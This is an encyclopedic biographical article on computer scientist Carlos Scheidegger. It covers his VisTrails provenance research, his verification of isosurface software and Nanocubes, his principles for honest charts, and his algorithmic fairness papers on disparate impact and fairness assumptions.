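# Carlos Scheidegger: from visualization research to algorithmic fairness and Posit

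## Doctoral work at Utah: recording how a visualization was made

Carlos Scheidegger is a Brazilian-born computer scientist who has worked on data visualization, the fairness of automated decisions, and software for scientific publishing. He earned his doctorate at the University of Utah, where he helped build VisTrails, a system that records how users create visualizations of their data. He joined AT&T Labs in 2009 and later became a professor at the University of Arizona. With Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, he wrote several early papers on algorithmic fairness, the study of how software that scores or sorts people can treat some groups unjustly. Since 2022 he has been an engineer at Posit, formerly RStudio, where he works on the publishing system Quarto.

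Scheidegger grew up in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. He told the University of Arizona's *Faculty Spotlight* (2020) that as an undergraduate he wanted to do research in programming languages but got an assistantship in computer graphics. He came to the United States for graduate school in 2005 and at first stayed with graphics. In a podcast interview, Talk Python's *Quarto* (2025), he said he moved away from it because the results he and his colleagues published depended heavily on parameter settings and other choices. Readers could hardly find out those choices from a paper, let alone compare their own work with it.

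This work led to Scheidegger's thesis, *Provenance of Exploratory Tasks in Scientific Visualization* (2014). The library copy is dated May 2014, but his committee approved the thesis on 23 October 2009. *Carlos Scheidegger*, an alumni profile from the SCI Institute, the Utah research centre where he studied, also gives 2009 as the year of his doctorate.

### Pipelines, provenance and reproducibility

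Turning raw measurements into a picture takes several steps. A program might read a hospital scan from a file, find the surface where the tissue density reaches a chosen value, colour that surface and draw it on the screen. This chain of steps is called a pipeline, or workflow. In the systems Scheidegger worked on, the user builds the pipeline as a diagram of boxes connected by lines. Each box is a module, which does one operation and has its own settings, called parameters. The lines carry data from one module to the next.

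People rarely get a diagram right the first time. They try several densities and colour schemes and two or three drawing methods, and they often learn most by comparing the results side by side. In the systems of the early 2000s, each new setting overwrote the last. Bavoil, Callahan and colleagues objected in *VisTrails*, the 2005 paper that introduced the system of that name, that scientists then had to remember which values had produced which image. Their leading example was CORIE, a forecasting project for the Columbia River that put thousands of new images on the web every day. Scientists usually coped by saving every variant under a file name chosen by hand, which Scheidegger thought hopeless beyond a handful of pipelines.

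The scientist here needs provenance, a record of the data, steps and settings behind a result and of how they changed. Reproducibility, the ability of other people to rerun the computation and get the same result, depends on provenance but also requires access to the data and the right software. Other workflow systems already kept provenance for finished results, so a user could find out which pipeline had produced an image. Scheidegger, Koop and colleagues (2007) added a layer above that in *Tackling the Provenance Challenge One Layer at a Time*. VisTrails logged each run and kept both the pipeline behind it and the history connecting one pipeline with the next. Scheidegger compared this to a laboratory notebook, which also includes the failed attempts.

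### Storing changes instead of pipelines

The first prototype did not yet work this way. It held each pipeline as a separate specification, and Bavoil and colleagues left a fuller history mechanism for later. Late in 2005 the team, led by Cláudio Silva, who was Scheidegger's advisor, and Juliana Freire, began a new version in the programming language Python. Three students did most of the early work, and the group later grew to about ten. Scheidegger claimed the provenance model and two of its applications, analogies and suggestions, as primarily his own efforts, and credited the storage layer to his fellow student David Koop. (Among the Utah professors he thanked in the thesis was Venkatasubramanian, his later co-author on fairness.)

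The new version saves the user's changes and no finished pipelines at all. A change might add a module, delete a connection or set a parameter to a new value. Mathematically, each change is a function *f* that takes one pipeline and returns another. If ∅ stands for the empty pipeline, then the version a user reaches after *n* changes is

*p* = *f*ₙ(… *f*₂(*f*₁(∅)) …)

and to open that version the system starts from nothing and replays the changes in order.

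Suppose a user has a CT scan of a head and makes four versions:

| Version | Made from | Change | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty pipeline | add modules that read the scan, extract the surface at density 500 and draw it | skin |
| B | A | set the density to 1150 | skull |
| C | B | colour the surface ivory | ivory skull |
| D | A | replace surface extraction with volume rendering, which draws the whole scan as a translucent mass | translucent head |

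(In practice VisTrails would store A as a run of small changes, one for each module, connection and setting.) The user made D last, after going back from C to A. In most programs, undoing back to A and then making a new change would erase B and C, but VisTrails keeps them and adds D on a second branch from A. The history forms a version tree with the empty pipeline at its root. When the user asks for C, the system replays the changes that lead through A and B to C, without applying D. The system never deletes a version, but users can hide the ones they do not want to see.

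Storing changes takes little space. Scheidegger measured 251 files, each holding one version tree, from students in two visualization courses. After compression, a change took an average of 137.6 bytes, including notes and labels. The small preview images in the files took more space than the history.

Rebuilding a pipeline by replaying its history could take more work than copying it. The versions that students had named were on average 118.20 changes away from the root, while the average pipeline had only 40.44 parts, counting modules, connections and parameter settings. Scheidegger's solution was to keep complete copies of some versions, called checkpoints, and to replay only from the nearest one. He showed that if a history has *n* versions, about √*n* randomly chosen checkpoints reduce the average replay to on the order of √*n* steps. For 10,000 versions, that is roughly 100 checkpoints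 and 100 steps.

The trees in the same student files were deep and had few branches. Most students seem to have worked more or less in a straight line, and a tree has the least advantage over an ordinary undo list for that kind of work.

### What the record makes possible

Comparing two pipelines from their diagrams alone is hard, because nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the best match between arbitrary graphs. VisTrails avoids this problem by using the version tree. In the example, C and D both descend from A, and every change has an inverse (the inverse of adding a module is deleting it), so the system can get from D to C by undoing the switch to volume rendering, setting the density to 1150 and colouring the surface ivory. This list of changes is the difference between the two pipelines. It may not be the shortest possible list, since it follows the steps the user took,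 but the system can find it quickly. VisTrails then overlays the two pipelines and uses colour to mark the modules that appear in only one.

When a difference is expressed as a list of changes, the user can also apply it to another pipeline. To create a visualization "by analogy", the user points to B and C and asks for the same change in the pipeline for, say, a knee scan. The change refers to a particular module in the head pipeline, but the knee pipeline has other modules, so the system first has to guess which modules play the same role.

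It begins by scoring every possible pair of modules on their ports, the sockets through which data goes in and out. The score is the number of ports the two have in common, divided by the total number of ports on both. It then lets each pair borrow some of the score of neighbouring pairs, on the reasoning that two modules with similar surroundings probably do similar jobs:

*new scores* = 0.15 × *average of the neighbours' scores* + 0.85 × *port scores*

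The system repeats this until the scores stop changing, a procedure close to the one Google's PageRank uses to rank web pages. VisTrails then matches each module with its highest-scoring partner and rewrites the list of changes accordingly. In one demonstration, Scheidegger chained three analogies to turn a simple pipeline that drew a protein from a file on disk into one that took a protein's name as input, fetched the data from an online database, drew a ball-and-stick model of the molecule and put the image into a web page.

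The matching can also go wrong. In one example from the thesis, the analogy should have inserted a step that resamples the input file before the rest of the pipeline uses it. VisTrails added and connected the new step but left the old connection from the raw file in place, so unprocessed data still bypassed the new step. The user has to find and delete the old connection. If the two pipelines have little in common, the matching is likely to be meaningless. An analogy always produces a new version, so the original stays unchanged even when the matching fails.

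VisComplete, the suggestion feature, draws on a whole collection of past pipelines rather than the single example used in an analogy. It works roughly the way a browser completes a web address. It counts how often each module has followed each chain of modules in the collection. When a user adds a module, it proposes the most likely continuation as faint boxes that the user can accept or ignore. It suggests only the pipeline's structure, not parameter values, even though unreported settings were what first led Scheidegger to this research.

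Scheidegger tested VisComplete on 2,875 pipelines that 30 students had built for five course assignments. He replayed the students' logged actions rather than having people use the feature, and assumed that at each step a user would look at up to ten suggestions and take the largest one that fitted the pipeline the student eventually built. Under that assumption, VisComplete could have saved over 50% of the operations on average, though savings on the fourth assignment ranged from 30% to 75%. The useful suggestion was almost always among the first four.

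These numbers are probably too high. The main test removed each student's own pipelines from the collection but kept everybody else's answers to the same assignment. A stricter test trained the system on the first four assignments and tried it on the fifth, then did the reverse, and the system did about equally well both ways. But the simulated user always knows what the finished pipeline will be, which real users often don't. Scheidegger acknowledged this and said that only a study with real users could show whether the interface and the predictions worked together.

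The record also saves computing time. For each module, VisTrails computes a signature, a short code derived from the module, its settings and everything that feeds into it. If the same signature has appeared before, the system reuses the earlier result. In the example, going from A to B changes the density but not the step that reads the scan, so VisTrails does not read the file again. Reuse is safe only if a module always gives the same output for the same input, so programmers have to switch it off for modules that save files or draw random numbers. In two case studies with many overlapping pipelines, the cache made the work 2 to 2.5 times faster. The Columbia River pipelines had no shared steps to reuse, and there the bookkeeping added less than 1% to the running time.

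### How people used it

A paper on this research won the Best Paper award at the 2007 IEEE Visualization conference, according to the SCI Institute. Evidence from users is more limited and more mixed.

Four collaborators reviewed VisTrails at the team's request. One, a high-energy physicist, found the part that runs pipelines entirely unsuited to his field, so he replaced it with his own and kept VisTrails for tracking history. He wrote that most provenance tools record what you did, but that VisTrails let him "use that as a starting point for new changes". Another reviewer rarely went back to old versions and found that they cluttered the screen. Because the reviewers were collaborators and therefore a friendly audience, their complaints perhaps deserve more weight than their praise.

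Scheidegger also ran a survey, which had 24 respondents when he wrote it up. Fifteen used the version tree in every session or more often, and five never used it. Nineteen had never used analogies, and only one used them with any regularity. Thirteen had never compared two pipelines with the visual difference tool. The survey could not cover VisComplete because it was not in the released software. Each respondent accounts for about four percentage points, but the gap between use of the version tree and use of the features built on top of it is too wide to be explained by the small sample. Scheidegger called the result somewhat disappointing. *VisTrails*, a later chapter by Freire, Koop and others on the team, attributes it partly to unfamiliar ideas and partly to poor documentation, and acknowledges that some users faced a steep learning curve.

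No one had tested whether the record helped people understand their data better. Scheidegger argued against judging this by how quickly people finished their work. He pointed out that an experimenter would finish sooner without a lab notebook, yet nobody takes that as a reason to give up notebooks. The objection is fair, but it left him without a measure, and he said he did not know how to design the right study.

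VisTrails could not make every result reproducible. It could not run two versions of the same software package together, so a tree that contained both could not be reproduced exactly. It also failed to record tools that wrote hidden temporary files unless someone wrapped those tools carefully, as Scheidegger and colleagues found with a set of brain-imaging programs. A stored file name was useless once someone had moved or edited the file, so the team later added storage that kept the data itself under version control. Scheidegger concluded in his thesis that a single missing piece is enough to make a result irreproducible. Still, the team partly solved the problem he had started from. Freire and colleagues described an add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX that let authors put a figure into a paper with a link to the pipeline that produced it. Scheidegger returned to this concern years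 later with Quarto.

By the time of the thesis, developers had built VisTrails' change-based record into ParaView and VisIt, two widely used visualization programs, and into a commercial add-on for the animation software Maya. Kepler, another workflow system, had adopted the caching method. Instructors at Utah and at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill taught with VisTrails. Scheidegger counted more than 10,000 downloads over two years, and the team later reported in a chapter more than 25,000 since the first public test version in January 2007, though downloads are a poor measure of regular use.

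The VisTrails site lists version 2.2.4, from May 2016, as the latest release, and the maintainers announced there that they had stopped maintaining the software as of 2018. The project may have continued in another form, since another version of the site's main page offers VisTrailsJL, written in Julia, as the current program and still lists version trees and analogies among its features.

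## Visualization research at AT&T Labs and the University of Arizona

Scheidegger's first full-time job after his doctorate was at AT&T's research labs. He told the University of Arizona that his lab there worked on a mix of visualization, algorithms, data analysis and statistics. He said on Talk Python that it also had a "really strong R team". R is a free programming language for statistics. Through work related to R, he came into contact with JJ Allaire, who was then founding RStudio, now Posit, and the two more or less kept in touch. The csauthors bibliography lists a 2015 paper of his on RCloud, a web-based environment for sharing analyses written in R.

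### Testing whether the picture is right

VisTrails could record how someone made a picture, but that record is of little use if the program that drew the picture had a bug. According to the SCI Institute, building computational experiments had made Scheidegger acutely aware of how bugs get into research, including his own. Kirby and Silva (2008), in *The Need for Verifiable Visualization*, had already called for stricter checks on visualization software, which hardly anyone tested against known answers as engineers routinely did with their simulations.

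Scheidegger and his Utah colleagues began with programs that extract a surface from three-dimensional data, such as the skull in a CT scan. Developers usually tested these programs by running them on complicated real datasets and looking at the results. But nobody knows the exact shape of a scanned skull, so a small error can be mistaken for anatomy. In *Verifiable Visualization for Isosurface Extraction* (2009), Etiene, Scheidegger and colleagues borrowed the method of manufactured solutions from engineering. The tester chooses a surface whose exact shape is known, feeds the program data for that surface, and measures how far the output is from it. Their main test surface was a sphere of radius 1, the set of points where *x*² + *y*² + *z*² − 1 = 0. The program receives the values of this function only at the points of a grid with spacing *h*.

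The output is never a perfect sphere, because the program builds it from flat triangles. What the test measures is how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. If *E* is the largest error and α a constant, theory predicts

*E* ≈ α*h*ᵖ

or, after taking logarithms, log *E* ≈ log α + *p* log *h*. The tester halves *h* several times, plots log *E* against log *h* and reads off *p* as the slope of the line. For the corners of the triangles, *p* should be 2 in programs that interpolate linearly between grid points, so halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. For the directions in which the triangles face, *p* should be 1.

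The team tested six publicly available programs and found bugs in two. One of them, Dual Contouring, scored 1.02 for the corners and −0.11 for the directions, so finer data did not improve the directions. The cause was a fixed limit on the number of steps in a search routine. The program reached that limit only on very fine grids, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the bug. After the team fixed it, the scores rose to 1.96 and 0.96.

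The other faulty program, Macet, was probably Scheidegger's own. It adjusts a standard method, Marching Cubes, to produce better-shaped triangles, and the csauthors bibliography lists a 2009 paper of his on that technique. The team found no way to make Macet's surfaces accurate while keeping its triangles well shaped. They could not tell whether the two aims conflict in principle or a better fix exists.

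The choice of test surface matters a good deal. Macet and another program, Afront, use a curved interpolation that reproduces a sphere almost exactly on any grid, so the sphere left hardly any error in the corners to measure. The method also doesn't examine the program's internal workings, so it gives little hint of where a bug is. It could not check whether a surface had the right number of holes or separate pieces, because these have no gradually shrinking error to plot.

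By 2012 Scheidegger was at AT&T. That year he, Etiene, Nonato and colleagues published *Topology Verification for Isosurface Extraction*, which tested whether programs produced surfaces with the correct holes and separate pieces. The team filled 1,000 small grids with random numbers, used them to calculate the topological features each surface must have, and compared these with the programs' output. At first Macet failed every test of whether its surfaces were properly joined up, because it skipped the outermost layer of grid cells. MC33, a program designed to get these features right, also had errors, and its author confirmed that one was a coding mistake.

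Only MCFlow passed every test. Etiene and colleagues had run the tests throughout its development and considered the result significant. It is fairly weak evidence that the tests are useful, since MCFlow's developers had corrected it until it passed. The errors found in software that other people had already released are better evidence. MCFlow's history does show why both sets of tests were needed. An early version produced surfaces with the right topology but the wrong shape, and the 2009 method exposed the problem.

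Meanwhile, Scheidegger was trying to move visualization into the web browser. A web page can draw quickly by using WebGL, an interface to the computer's graphics processor, but programming that processor is very different from programming the rest of the page. Facet, a small language embedded in the web environment, was meant to bridge that gap. The SCI Institute described it as still very much in progress.

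### Nanocubes: counting in advance

*Nanocubes for Real-Time Exploration of Spatiotemporal Datasets* (Lins, Klosowski and Scheidegger, 2013) describes a system that counts data beforehand so that a map can redraw while an analyst drags the mouse. For a map of 210 million tweets, rereading every tweet for each new view would take far too long. The system builds on the data cube, a database technique that calculates and stores totals for every combination of attributes.

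The paper explains the idea with five tweets. Two came from the east coast of the United States, one from an Android phone and one from an iPhone. One came from an Android phone in Asia, and two came from iPhones in South Africa and Australia. If the world map is cut into quarters, the stored counts are:

| Region | Android | iPhone | Any device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Northeast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
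| Southeast | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole world | 2 | 3 | 5 |

To find the number of tweets from the northwest, the system looks up the stored count, 2, without reading the tweets. A real nanocube keeps dividing each quarter into four, to 17 levels for the tweets and 25 for some other datasets, so an analyst can ask about a continent or a few city blocks. If a rectangle doesn't match a single square, the system adds up the counts for the smallest set of squares that covers it.

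The system handles time differently, storing each count as a list of running totals. If the total is 3 at the end of hour 3 and 7 at the end of hour 6, then four tweets went out in hours 4 to 6. The system looks up the two totals and subtracts, so it doesn't need a separate count for every possible period.

Data cubes need a lot of memory because the number of combinations grows very quickly as attributes are added. A nanocube stores only the combinations that occur. It also avoids storing duplicates. If all the tweets in a square lie in the same quarter of it, the square and the quarter have identical counts, so the system keeps one copy for both. Without this sharing, the full Twitter nanocube would have been four times as large and one for US flights 16.5 times as large.

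| Dataset | Records | Memory | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins on the social network Brightkite | 4.5 million | 1.6 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| US commercial flights, 1987–2008 | 121 million | 2.3 GB | 31 minutes |
| Tweets, by device | 210 million | 10.2 GB | 1.2 hours |
| Tweets, by device, language and application | 210 million | 46.4 GB | 5.9 hours |
| Mobile phone calls in one month | 1.04 billion | 3.6 GB | 3.1 hours |

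Once the system had built a nanocube, queries took 0.8 milliseconds on average and 12 milliseconds at most. Delays came mostly from the network and the users. Someone looking at a national map of the tweets could zoom in on Chicago and see that Android phones were more popular than iPhones south and west of the city, a pattern too small to see on the national map.

The number of records is a poor predictor of how much memory a nanocube needs. The nanocube for a billion phone calls took up less than a tenth of the space of the one for the full Twitter data, partly because calls were logged at fixed cell towers, so many shared the same combination of place, time and duration. Adding language and application to the tweets more than quadrupled the memory needed. The phone call nanocube fit in the 16 GB of a high-end laptop at the time, but the full Twitter nanocube needed nearly three times that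 much. Lins and colleagues wrote in the abstract that their data cube fits in a laptop's memory "even for billions of entries", but their largest datasets had only about one billion. They acknowledged that nanocubes took more memory than they would like.

A nanocube also cannot return an individual record or delete one after it has been added. It allows only one location per record, so a user can map where flights took off but cannot combine that with where they landed. The team released the software as open source. Later, at Arizona, Scheidegger worked on Hashedcubes (Pahins, Comba and colleagues, 2016), a simpler successor designed for desktops and laptops with 16 to 32 GB of memory. Its queries typically took up to 30 milliseconds, longer than the Nanocubes average but still barely noticeable to a user.

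*Real-Time Exploration of Large Spatiotemporal Datasets based on Order Statistics* (2019) raises a more basic objection, that the totals in a data cube do not represent the actual distribution of the data and so can bias results or hide important features. Nanocubes can store what is needed to compute means and variances, but a median cannot be computed by adding and subtracting the medians of smaller squares. This hardly matters for a map of tweet counts, but it could matter a lot for flight delays, because an average delay of ten minutes might mean that every flight was slightly late or that a few were extremely late.

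### Three principles for honest charts

A chart can mislead even when its numbers are correct and the program that drew it has no bugs. In *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (2014), Scheidegger and Gordon Kindlmann, a visualization researcher at the University of Chicago, looked for a way to find such faults that depends less on a designer's taste. They contributed equally to the paper.

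They distinguish the data, the form in which a computer stores the data, and the picture. A list of countries, for instance, has to be stored in some order, even though a set of countries has no order of its own. Let *d* be the data, *r*₁ and *r*₂ two ways of storing them, and *v* the drawing method. If α is a change to the data and ω the matching change to the picture, then

*v*(*r*₂(α(*d*))) = ω(*v*(*r*₁(*d*)))

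In other words, changing the data and then drawing them gives the same picture as drawing them first and then changing the picture. The three principles concern how α and ω should match:

- **Representation invariance.** If the data stay the same, the picture should too, however the computer stores them. A chart that breaks this rule has a "hallucinator", because it creates an impression out of an accident of storage.
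- **Unambiguous data depiction.** Different data should give different pictures. Otherwise the chart has a "confuser". A treemap, which shows a hierarchy as rectangles inside rectangles, can look the same for two quite different hierarchies.
- **Visual-data correspondence.** An important change in the data should produce a clear and fitting change in the picture, and the reverse. On a map of height above and below sea level, swapping land for sea should swap each colour for its opposite. If an important change gets lost in the picture, the chart has a "jumbler", and if an obvious visual pattern stands for nothing important, it has a "misleader".

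Their worked example is a *New York Times* chart of the percentages of women and men employed as senior managers in different countries, which showed the countries in a row, each with a bar for women and a dot for men. Sorting the countries by the women's rate, the men's rate or the gap gives different impressions of the same numbers, so the chart breaks the first principle. Two redesigns by the economist Jonathan Schwabish made it easier to compare women and men but still depended on the order of the countries.

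A scatterplot removes the problem. Each country becomes a dot, with the men's rate on the horizontal axis and the women's on the vertical, so reordering the list doesn't move any dots. But a plain scatterplot does poorly on the third principle, because when the gap between women and men widens, the dot moves diagonally and the reader has no line to measure that movement against. Kindlmann and Scheidegger added a diagonal line where the two rates are equal and a short line from each dot to it, whose length shows the gap. A reader can then see that the United States differs from Britain mainly in the gap and from Italy mainly in how many people work in senior management at all.

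The scope of the principles depends on what the designer counts as data. In a chart meant to show a ranking, for example, the order is part of the data rather than an artifact of storage. Fixing one fault can also cause another. If a designer colours the lines in a crowded chart to tell them apart, the colours may depend on the order of the list. Even the final scatterplot does not directly show the gap relative to the total. The paper tested none of its redesigns on readers. It presented the theory as a complement to user studies and said it could suggest what to test.

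The vocabulary has had some influence since. *Paper: An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, a later note on a University of Wisconsin site, says the work has held up well and influenced the note writer's thinking "a lot". In *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy*, Kindlmann and Scheidegger reported that the principles could tie together an introductory course if the mathematics did not put students off. Students understood the framework better when their teachers linked it to ideas they already knew.

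### Arizona

Scheidegger joined the University of Arizona around 2014. The Nanocubes paper, accepted in August 2013, lists him at AT&T in Florham Park, New Jersey. The algebraic paper of December 2014 lists him at Arizona, with a note that he had finished the work while at AT&T. He was an associate professor by October 2020.

At Arizona, Scheidegger was part of the Humans, Data, and Computers Lab in the computer science department. The lab described its subject as the ways computer science interacts with human experience. It continued much of his work from AT&T, including fast data structures and the mathematics of chart design, and added research on discrimination by data-driven systems. Joshua Levine joined in autumn 2016 and received an early-career award from the US Department of Energy two years later. The lab's funders included the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy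 and AT&T.

Some of his later visualization research was on neural networks, including *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021), which is listed in the csauthors bibliography. UMAP is a method for laying out complex data on a flat map so that similar items tend to be close together.

In October 2020 he told the University of Arizona that he was spending a sabbatical year at NOIRLab, the US national centre for ground-based optical astronomy, working with astronomers on ANTARES, a system for detecting rare events in the sky. He has since left Arizona for Posit. Nearly a decade after it began, the HDC Lab is no longer active, and its web pages remain only as an archive.

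## Fairness research with Friedler and Venkatasubramanian

Scheidegger came to fairness research by chance. In a 2020 interview with the University of Arizona, he said he had run into an unnamed former professor at a conference about six years earlier, around the time he moved to Arizona, and asked to join them for lunch. They ended up writing one of the early papers in the field. His regular co-authors on the subject were Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, then at the University of Utah.

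### Testing data for disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberate discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral process has widely different outcomes for different groups. The Supreme Court introduced the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), when it stopped a company from choosing workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both closely tied to race. Disparate impact is not automatically illegal, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity.

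The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, uses the 80% rule as a rule of thumb for detecting disparate impact. A company fails the test if the minority group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the majority group's. For example, a company that hires 30% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants fails because the ratio is 0.6.

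This calculation requires the company's decisions. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) looked for a way to tell whether a data set could lead any algorithm to have a disparate impact, without inspecting the algorithm, which might be a trade secret. Their test tries to predict the protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination, from the rest of the data. If nobody can work out an applicant's race from those data, an algorithm that uses only them can't systematically favour one race.

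Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of that prediction. If 90% of applicants are white, a program that always guesses "white" is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing. The team instead used the balanced error rate, which averages the predictor's error rates on the two groups regardless of group size. Always guessing "white" gives an error rate of 0 for white applicants and 1 for the others, so the balanced error rate is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

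To connect this measure with the 80% rule, the team treated the hiring decision itself as a guess about race: everyone hired counts as majority and everyone rejected as minority. Let π₀ be the share of minority applicants the company hires and π₁ the share of majority applicants. The guess is wrong for the minority applicants who got the job and the majority applicants who didn't, so

*balanced error rate* = (π₀ + (1 − π₁)) / 2 = (1 + π₀ − π₁) / 2

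With rates of 30% and 50%, this is 0.40. For a company exactly at the limit of the 80% rule, if β is the minority group's selection rate, the majority's rate is β/0.8, or 1.25β. The balanced error rate is then

(1 + β − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

which is the threshold for the test. For β = 0.3 it comes to 0.4625. The example company's decisions give away race with an error of only 0.40, so the test flags the data. In practice, the tester trains a program to predict the protected attribute with as low a balanced error rate as possible, and certifies the data only if the error stays above the threshold.

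The certificate depends heavily on β. Suppose the best predictor has an error of 0.48. At a selection rate of 30%, the data pass. But a more selective employer could use the same data to hire 5% of minority applicants and 9% of majority applicants. The error would still be 0.48, but the ratio of the two hiring rates would be only 0.56. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee becomes meaningless as β approaches zero, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them. The test also assumes the best possible predictor, and a weak one could miss patterns that a better hiring algorithm would find.

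In the team's experiments, only a few datasets very close to the threshold passed the test but still broke the 80% rule, probably because of errors in estimating β.

### Repairing the data

If the data fail, the team's second procedure changes them so that they no longer reveal the protected attribute. It ranks people within their own group and gives those with the same rank the same new value, halfway between the two groups' old values. The paper illustrates this with invented test scores:

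| Rank within own group | Man's score | Woman's score | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 400 | 550 | 475 |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 750 | 625 |

After the repair, men and women have the same distribution of scores, so a person's sex can't be inferred from their score. Everyone keeps their rank among people of the same sex. An employer who finds this too drastic can choose a partial repair, which moves each score only part of the way toward its fully repaired value.

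The team tested the repair on three datasets. The first contained the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters, with race as the protected attribute. The second classified 1,000 Germans as good or bad credit risks, with age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. The third recorded whether each of 48,842 adults earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. All three initially failed the 80% rule, and the repair could make each of them pass.

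The loss of usefulness from repair varied widely between datasets. The team measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome, so random guessing scores 50%. Full repair lowered the score from about 74% to 72% on the income data, but from about 72% to 50% on the credit data, which made those predictions no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspected that this difference came from the data, since other fairness methods had the same trouble. They reported better accuracy than competing methods at any given level of fairness, although some of the gain may have come from how they set up their prediction programs.

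Using these scores assumes that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to predict. If past lenders unfairly rated young people as bad risks, some of the measured loss in accuracy comes from no longer copying their prejudice. The team also made this point but had no better outcomes to measure against.

The proof that the repair works covers one column of data at a time. Two repaired columns together could still reveal a person's group, for instance if high scores on two tests often went together for men but not for women. The method also requires values with a natural order, so the team left out unordered categories.

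Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, tested several repair methods on artificial data. Full repair by Feldman and colleagues' method removed nearly all the difference between groups, more than any other method, but also moved the data furthest from the original in this respect. Poe and El Mestari inferred that predictions from the repaired data would be inaccurate if the original sample was representative. They did not measure prediction accuracy, so the fall to 50% on the credit data is stronger evidence of the same problem.

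The repair also raises a legal difficulty, because the program has to know each person's group to rank them within it. The firefighters' exam came from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, a city set aside the exam results because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues noted the circularity but did not resolve it.

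Federal enforcement has since retreated. By mid-2026 the Justice Department had accused the EEOC of breaking civil rights law with its guidelines (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*), and the Education Department had stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The fairness toolkit AIF360 still includes the repair method as "Disparate Impact Remover", but Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, could not find its general approach or definition of fairness described in the toolkit's documentation.

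### Two assumptions about fairness

The 80% rule takes for granted that groups should have similar outcomes. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, asked what someone has to believe about the world for that to be the right goal. They described a decision in terms of three "spaces":

- The **construct space** contains the true qualities on which a decision should rest. A college might want to admit students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal.
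- The **observed space** contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a score from a survey about grit.
- The **decision space** contains the outcomes, such as admission or rejection.

Nobody can observe the construct space, and the measurements may be poor substitutes for it. In one of the paper's examples, the construct is a prisoner's propensity to commit crime and the measurement is a family history of crime.

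Friedler and colleagues called a process fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. They called it non-discriminatory if it doesn't distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. Both definitions refer to the construct space, so checking either one requires an assumption about that space.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. A college can then be fair by treating applicants with similar measurements similarly. If the measured difference between two applicants is off by at most δ, and the decision rule adds an error of at most δ′, the total error is at most δ + δ′.

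The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same range of true qualities, so any large differences in the measurements come from bias. A college can then avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes.

Suppose two groups average 60 and 70 points on an entrance test. If the test is accurate, admitting equal shares of both groups means turning away some applicants in favour of less able ones. If the groups are equally able and the test is biased by ten points, admitting by score carries that bias into the college. Each policy is right under one assumption and wrong under the other:

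| Policy | Measurements are accurate | Groups are equal but measurements are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people with similar measurements similarly | fair | discriminatory |
| Give groups similar outcomes | unfair | non-discriminatory |

Friedler and colleagues put their own earlier work in the second column because it uses the 80% rule, which assumes that "we're all equal". They also found a limit to the first assumption. If a college can only accept or reject applicants, it must have a cut-off, and two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. Such a decision can't be fair to everyone in the paper's strict sense, even with accurate measurements.

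This result is easy to confuse with a theorem often called the "impossibility of fairness", which concerns error rates and needs no construct space. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan explains the theorem through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He writes that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. The program's maker, Northpointe, and others replied that a "high risk" label meant a similar chance of reoffending for both races.

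Both can be true. Suppose a program labels 50 of the 100 people in one group high risk, and 25 of the 100 in another. In each group, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. The program then wrongly labels as high risk 20 of the 60 people in the first group who don't reoffend (33%), but only 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). The theorem shows that a program can't equalise both kinds of measure unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

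Green objects that this kind of research examines the moment of decision and leaves out what comes before and after it. Discrimination in housing, schooling and policing can affect how likely people are to commit crimes. A perfectly accurate program would then still recommend jailing more Black defendants, and so punish them for unjust conditions. Green would rather reduce the underlying disadvantages and lower the stakes of the decision, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of detention. He was criticising the field in general and cited Feldman and colleagues only as one example.

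The best available reply predates Green's article. Friedler and colleagues allowed a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control that the decision should disregard. They also concluded that researchers should always state their value assumptions. The second reading answers part of the objection, because a college can use it to avoid penalising applicants for having attended bad schools. It doesn't settle whether courts should detain people on the basis of predictions at all. Green accepted that formal methods are appropriate where the differences between groups don't reflect social hierarchy and the decisions don't make that hierarchy worse.

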